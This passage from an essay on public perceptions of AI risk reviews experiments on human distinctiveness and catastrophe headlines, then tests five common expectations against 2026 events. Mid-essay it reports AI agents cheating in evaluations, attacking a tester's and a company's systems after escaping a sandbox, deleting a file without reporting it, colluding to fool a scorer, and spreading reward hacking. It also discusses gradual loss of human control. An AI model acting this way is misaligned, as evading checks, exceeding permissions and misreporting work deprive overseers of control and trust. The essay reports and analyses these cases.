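A second experiment with 350 people found a similar drop, from 5.27 to 4.85. Ratings for feeling, desire and personality stayed above 6 whichever text people read. Unlike Santoro and Monin's participants, these people didn't place more value on the traits that robots lack, perhaps because the ratings were already near the top of the scale.

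Xu and colleagues asked whether planning is more essential for humans or for robots, and putting both on one scale is a problem. Someone who has just learned that ChatGPT plans well may decide that planning is now essential for robots, and move their answer towards the robot end without thinking planning any less important for humans. Santoro and Monin avoided this by asking only about humans, which could explain why they found no devaluing of shared traits.

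Another explanation, from Xu and colleagues, is that earlier studies used abilities that people had long shared with machines, such as calculating and detecting sounds. People's pride depends little on those. Thought and planning are closer to what people value in themselves, so people have more to lose when machines acquire them. Researchers could test this by asking Santoro and Monin's question about the abilities on Xu's list.

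It is also uncertain how much of this is defensive. In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues asked people whether the boundary between humans and machines was blurring. They treated agreement as a sign of feeling threatened, though someone can agree without minding. People who had read about capable robots agreed more, by about a point on a seven-point scale, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the drop in how essential they considered agency.

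The third experiment manipulated the blurring directly. Among 330 people, those who read that robots' behaviour was enough to show humanlike agency rated agency at 4.63, compared with 4.84 for those who read that it wasn't. The difference is only 0.21 points, with a p-value of 0.034, so the evidence that threat causes the change is rather thin.

People could produce the same results without defending anything. Someone asked what makes a whale a whale may mention its size, but may mention the sea instead if they have just seen an elephant. Similarly, people who have just read about clever machines may reasonably take "essential to being human" to mean "what sets humans apart" and choose accordingly.

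Some of the best evidence for defensiveness comes from studies of art. In four experiments with 1,708 people, *Defending humankind* found that the familiar bias against pictures labelled as AI-made was stronger in people who believed that only humans can be creative. *The AI effect* can't show whether people are becoming more attached to creativity in general, because creativity isn't on Santoro and Monin's list.

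*AI-induced dehumanization* found that when machines have social and emotional abilities, people attribute more mind to them but see real people as less human. In one experiment, described in LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, people who had seen robots display emotional behaviour, such as dancing, were more willing to support replacing workers' meals with shakes. The effect reversed when the robots had extreme abilities that no human has. People may therefore emphasise how humans differ from a machine when it seems alien and downplay those differences when it seems friendly.

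None of this shows that people become more afraid when they defend their distinctiveness. Santoro and Monin measured what people consider essential to being human, and someone can decide that love matters more than logic without expecting machines to take over. Złotowski's team did measure threats to identity alongside threats to safety and jobs, and the practical threats often mattered more. Wounded pride probably adds to the fear of AI, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause.

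### Headlines about catastrophe

Most people have seen alarming headlines about AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effects of such headlines in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Critics had argued that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does, which would suit the companies responsible for that harm.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't distort the results.

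Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. Not every study included all three questions.

The headlines about catastrophe raised fear of catastrophe. In the first study, people who saw them rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. In the third, with a new sample, the difference was 0.25, which is a good replication by the standards of this subject. But the third study also included a ten-point version of the question, and there the difference was 0.31, about half as large relative to the length of the scale. That difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

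The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If all 69 effects were zero, chance alone would make three or four look significant at the usual 5% threshold.

To judge whether the headlines crowded out other worries, they compared concern about immediate harms in the same two groups:

| Question about immediate harms | Study | Change after headlines about catastrophe | P-value after adjustment |
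|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Five of the six changes are increases, though only one is clearly significant. The one decrease, of 0.42, came in the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe thought that immediate harms would matter less. The critics had predicted this effect, but it narrowly missed significance. The larger third study didn't reproduce it, so it may well have been chance.

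The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the evidence, as does its introduction, which states without qualification that such headlines don't distract people from immediate harms. The results section is more careful, reporting no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. The figures support about that much. They are strong evidence against a large distraction effect, but the study could have missed a small one.

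People also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen, but they rated the impact of both about equally. One would expect human extinction to score well above biased software. They may not have pictured the catastrophe very literally, or they may have given any serious harm a high score, which left little room to rate extinction higher.

Campaigners have drawn practical conclusions from results like these. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, argue that warnings of extinction haven't led to sustained public action, and that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They were looking for messages that mobilise people, which is different from finding out what people believe, because someone could be fully convinced by a warning and still not know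 what to do about it.

Nobody knows how long any of these effects last. Hoes and Gilardi questioned people once, just after they had read the headlines, and the experiments on Corion and on robot agency worked in much the same way. A shift of a quarter of a point might disappear by the next morning, or grow if people see similar headlines every day. Stapels and Eyssel argue that films contribute to people's mixed feelings about autonomous robots, and five headlines can't add much to what people have absorbed from a lifetime of films. Santoro and Monin, writing on the website of the SPSP, an association of social psychologists, ask whether people who use AI routinely still feel threatened by its advances. Only studies that follow the same people for months could answer that.

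The experiments covered here also leave the singularity itself largely untested, because none of them compares people told that a machine will improve itself with people told that it won't. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, asked 159 people about machines that surpass human intelligence and improve themselves, but they compared existing attitudes and didn't vary the description.

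The argument about distraction has since moved from individuals to institutions. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the headline experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful and points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. This distinction is reasonable, because a survey respondent can rate both extinction and biased software nine out of ten, while a parliamentary committee with one afternoon for AI has to choose which to discuss.

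## Which expectations about AI risk has this picture encouraged, and were they right?

A committee that has one afternoon to discuss AI will probably spend it on the danger its members expect. Five expectations keep coming up in public debate, and by December 2026 there was enough experience to check them.

### That a machine does only what it is told

Hartree told readers of *The Times* in 1946 that computers "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do", and Nicholas Carr still found this reassuring in 2015. The expectation rests on the calculation-only frame, in which a machine that merely calculates presumably adds nothing to its instructions.

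Hartree was right about his own machines, because a programmer had written out every step. Today engineers write a training procedure, which sets billions of numbers inside a model, and a user asks the model for something in English. The computer still carries out its program exactly, but nobody can read those numbers and work out what it will do with the request. Hartree's statement is still true in that sense, but it no longer helps users, who want to know whether the machine will do what they asked in the way they meant.

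The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its own hacking exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network without breaking certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. In one exercise, which staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

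The hope that a clear order would stop AI models from cheating seems only partly justified. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than they had without one.

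Hacking exercises may make a model more likely to misbehave, since they reward it for getting round obstacles. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents (models that carry out a job by themselves, step by step) cheat on more ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

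| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In 1,000 tasks like these, the best model would cheat about eight times and the worst about 628 times. The figures are averages over only 25 scenarios, so small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

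The spread is too wide to be due to chance, and three of the models in the table come from the same company. AISI likewise found no clear link between a model's capability and how much it cheats, and concluded that the details of training matter a lot. Hartree thought all computers were obedient by nature, but obedience now seems to be something engineers can achieve to varying degrees, and a few models come close to full obedience on these tests.

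### That danger begins when the machine wakes up

In the awakening story, the danger starts when a machine becomes conscious. Saavedra-Rivano, in a paper that Bareis and colleagues reviewed, starts a new period when AI entities "acquire self-consciousness". Bareis and colleagues object that such writers tend to assume machines will reach this state, without explaining how more computing power would produce it.

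The expectation that machines must become conscious before they become dangerous has so far been a poor guide in practice. When a Google engineer announced in 2022 that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient, nothing dangerous followed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test escaped from their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had reported that they had become conscious. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the program that scored the test.

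This behaviour makes sense if training had led the agents to pursue high scores. It doesn't prove that they felt nothing, because nobody has a test for that. But people watching only for signs of consciousness would have had no reason to worry about these agents in particular, even though the agents had tried to reach forbidden systems.

Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable alternative. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning that models wrote out as they worked often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead. AISI points out that some of the models may have misunderstood the rules, although people who know the films may take this behaviour as a sign of a guilty mind.

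Someone who holds the expectation could still argue that these incidents were minor and that a real catastrophe would require a conscious machine. No such catastrophe has occurred, so nothing so far can refute this. But it is a much weaker claim than the one in the films, because it allows for machines breaking into companies' systems before they become conscious.

### That creative work is the last to be automated

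When the War Department presented ENIAC, it treated creative thinking as something only people do, and the grandmaster Nick De Firmian still held that view after Deep Blue's victory. If they were right, we would expect machines to take over routine and manual jobs first and creative ones last, if ever.

The job market of late 2026 doesn't follow this order. Fortune reported in December that the bank Goldman Sachs saw AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Marketing and graphic design involve a good deal of creative work. Meanwhile, Goldman estimated that construction work connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend, so AI had increased the demand for manual workers.

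AI's effect on employment still looks fairly small. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. The count is rough, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

Layoffs are an especially poor measure for creative work. Many illustrators and copywriters are freelancers, and layoff counts don't include freelancers whose clients stop calling or graduates whom design agencies never hire. The effect on these occupations could be considerably larger than the layoff figures indicate, but Goldman's total doesn't separate designers from other workers.

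The expectation probably failed because people assumed that jobs would be hard for machines for the same reasons they are hard for people. A picture for an advertisement is a computer file, and companies had millions of similar files to train a program on. If the program draws a hand with six fingers, the client sees the mistake at once and asks for another picture, at almost no cost. But one bad mistake by a self-driving truck may kill someone. So the seriousness of mistakes and the supply of examples may predict the order in which jobs are automated better than how much imagination a job takes.

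Much commercial design was always routine, and most people who earn a living from creative work do some routine work. Even if the most original artists still have nothing to fear, as a defender of creative work could argue, that wouldn't much comfort a student deciding whether to train as a graphic designer.

### That the threat will look like a hostile robot

Musk's demon and the *Terminator* robots that the truck driver Ron Theusch had in mind both mean us harm. Some serious commentary uses similar language. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) summarised the view of leading researchers and executives: superintelligent systems may escape human control "and turn against us". That wording fits Skynet better than Bostrom's paperclip machine.

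The incidents of 2026 involved software, and most were less dramatic. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. In another they found keys for accessing Department of Education data, but gathered only public information. OpenAI then paused training of its latest models and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

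*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts and sorts them into categories that can overlap. Overeagerness is the largest category, with 43 per cent of reports, and 17 per cent involve destructive actions. Fewer than 1 per cent involve a hidden backdoor, the kind of thing one would expect from a plotting machine.

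About 79 per cent of the incidents caused little or no lasting harm, while 121 (3.4 per cent) caused critical or irreversible harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI model sorted them into categories. People also seldom post about agents that work properly, so the collection can't show how common misbehaviour is. It does give some idea of what misbehaviour looks like, which is usually closer to carelessness than to Skynet's deliberate attack on humanity.

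The villain in the films is also usually a single machine with a plan. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating can spread through a group of agents without any single agent planning it. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

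Vaid's results suggest that when a company catches an agent cheating, it should shut down the agent and also remove the cheat from the record before other agents see it. A company that expects a ringleader might only shut down the first agent it catches.

The films were right, however, that machines could get round the precautions people take against them, as real agents did in July. It can't have mattered much to the staff at Hugging Face whether the programs breaking into their systems hated them. Hostility is a poor predictor of where the danger will come from, though some of the results may still look hostile.

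Headlines can bring back the image of AI as a villain. In August 2026, *Scientific American* ran Stokel-Walker's article *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* under a headline about agents that "went 'rogue' again". AISI is more careful in its own account, where it uses the word "cheating" "without necessarily implying deceptive intent".

### That change will come at one sudden moment

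In the *Terminator* films, everything changes on the day Skynet becomes self-aware. Some scholars expect a change nearly as abrupt, usually because of Good's feedback loop. Bareis and colleagues quote one of them, Torres, who suggests that human-level AI could be "a momentary flash" on the way to superintelligence. They complain that such writers seldom explain what warning signs to look for.

The best measurements so far show very fast but fairly regular progress. METR, the evaluator that studied the pace of research at Anthropic, also tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

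If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 21 per cent a month, or roughly tenfold a year. Somebody who uses the latest models every week would notice steady improvement but probably no sudden jump. After trying a model once and coming back two years later, the same person would find that it could handle tasks about 100 times as long. Progress can therefore seem gradual to an engineer who uses the models often and sudden to a voter who rarely does, which may be one reason people disagree about whether the singularity has begun.

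METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and a model that succeeds half the time on a 27-hour task can't simply replace someone who does such work reliably. The regular curve also doesn't rule out a later jump. METR's earlier finding that AI had sped up research at Anthropic is what one would expect early in Good's loop. Bareis and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's view that clear evidence may appear only within two years of human-level AI. If he is right, we can infer little about what comes next from gradual progress so far.

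Another possibility is that humans lose control without any decisive moment. Jedlička summarises the best-known account, in which Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe "gradual disempowerment" in three areas:

- In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make business decisions, until human labour and judgement hardly matter.
- In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses to hold their attention.
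- In politics, officials hand decisions to AI systems, and the state becomes efficient but no longer answers to voters.

These changes could reinforce one another. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has to take some notice of what they want. If machines did nearly all the work, the government could ignore its citizens, and those who got most of their news from machines might find it harder to organise against it. Institutions would stop serving people without any battle between humans and robots, and by the time most people noticed, they might have no way to change course.

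Jedlička thinks such accounts make it too easy for machines to prevail, because every feedback in them makes matters worse and hardly anyone fights back. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He expects people to protest, organise and sometimes reverse course. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its latest models while lawmakers and experts were pressing for a slowdown, which gives his view some support. But this was a temporary stop by one company, and competition gives companies and governments a strong reason to pursue the technology before anyone else does.

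Nobody has a good measure of human influence over society, so it is hard to tell whether gradual disempowerment has begun, and the idea is hard to refute. But anyone who watches only for a sudden moment would miss a gradual loss of influence, which is a good reason to watch for both.

### The people behind the machine

All five expectations are about what machines will do, and some critics think this focus is a mistake. The technology ethicist Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio proposed that "AI system" should mean the program together with the people who build, own and use it. According to Anthis and colleagues' summary, Johnson and Verdicchio argue that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with the human autonomy that drives the harm.

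Their advice is useful for reading the news. A report that "AI agents went rogue and attacked a company" leaves out who put them in a position to do it. A reporter could instead write that OpenAI trained its agents to pursue high scores, gave them a hacking test, and ran it in an environment they could escape. This version includes several decisions that people could have made differently, and makes it easier to ask who should pay for the damage. The calculation-only frame leads people to overlook what a machine might do unprompted, while the awakening story draws attention away from those who set it up.

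Johnson and Verdicchio are right about responsibility, but we also want to predict what a system will do. If a dog bites a child, the owner may be entirely to blame, but it still matters whether the dog is likely to bite again. Nobody at AISI wanted a model to attack the institute's own systems, and its staff couldn't have predicted what the model would try by listing everyone who worked on the test; they had to study its behaviour.

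Calling a machine autonomous doesn't have to excuse its makers. If anything, a company that knows its agents may act in ways nobody asked for has more reason to take precautions. Problems arise when a company uses the machine's autonomy as an excuse, or when reporters write as if nobody had built the machine.

### Did the descriptions cause the expectations?

Many of the mistaken expectations fit one of the two descriptions of AI, but that doesn't prove the description produced them. A few writers make the connection explicit. Hartree, for example, argued from how a computer works to what it could never do. It is much less certain whether the wider public reasoned the same way.

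| Expectation | Description it fits | Evidence of a link among the public |
|---|---|---|
| It does only what it is told | Calculation-only frame | Plausible only. Most Canadians in 1971 called the computer a mathematical machine, yet most also saw almost no limit to what it could do |
| Danger begins when it wakes up | Awakening story | Partly traced. In an experiment, people who read that an assistant had feelings also assumed that it was more autonomous |
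| Creative work comes last | Calculation-only frame | Plausible only. The main experiments on how descriptions affect fear didn't vary creativity |
| The threat is a hostile robot | Awakening story | Plausible only. People mention *Terminator* without prompting, but science-fiction fans tend to trust AI more |
| Change comes in one moment | Awakening story and the intelligence explosion | Plausible only. No experiment has tested it |

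Only one link has been even partly traced. Expecting a machine with feelings to be independent is just one step in the awakening story, and the experiment doesn't show that this expectation leads people to ignore dangers from machines that feel nothing.

People's expectations about AI may also shape how they describe it. Anthis and colleagues found that people who work in AI choose descriptions partly to deal with practical problems, such as deciding who is responsible for harm or explaining their work to friends and family. Someone who already wants to hold companies to account has a reason to call AI a tool, while someone who already fears losing control may describe it as a mind.

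Experience also helps explain the belief that machines are obedient. For about seventy years, nearly every computer that ordinary people used did follow fixed instructions, and its mistakes usually came from someone's typing or programming errors. People could have come to believe what Hartree told readers of *The Times* just by using a pocket calculator.

### How officials and laws describe the danger

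The most prominent recent warnings from officials are mainly about control. On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. His office says he wants a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, none of which requires deciding whether a machine is conscious.

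Burnham also warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it would improve itself without human direction. This is Good's loop, and the warning repeats the expectation of one decisive moment. It could make his proposals seem more urgent than a warning about slow change would. But if several years pass without an obvious tipping point, voters could conclude that the danger was imaginary, even as human influence gradually declines.

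President Trump has described AI development mainly as a race. Condon reports that Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but that he considers the fears overblown and said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China. Wanting to win the race doesn't depend on a view of machine minds either, since someone who thinks AI will soon be extremely powerful could be even keener to have it first.

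Laws on advanced AI mostly avoid the question too. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy" and its ability to infer outputs from its inputs. California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, counts a model escaping its developer's control among the catastrophic risks that companies must plan for. It also covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and conduct that would be a crime, such as theft or murder, if a human had committed it. Describing the conduct this way lets the law deal with what a machine does without deciding whether it meant to.

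New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require companies that develop large frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The law partly addresses Johnson and Verdicchio's complaint because it places these duties on companies.

A law can avoid the question of consciousness and still be speculative. Bareis and colleagues criticise SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, for addressing harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". They think such laws draw attention away from the harm AI already does. But if lawmakers wait until a dangerous model exists, they may be too late to require precautions before anyone trains it. The incidents of 2026 have also made some of the bill's concerns seem less remote.

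Machine consciousness would matter to the law if a country wanted to protect AI systems themselves, for instance by banning people from making them suffer, because a legislature could hardly write such a ban without saying which machines can suffer. But it can require a company to report an escaped agent within 72 hours even if no one knows whether the agent is conscious.
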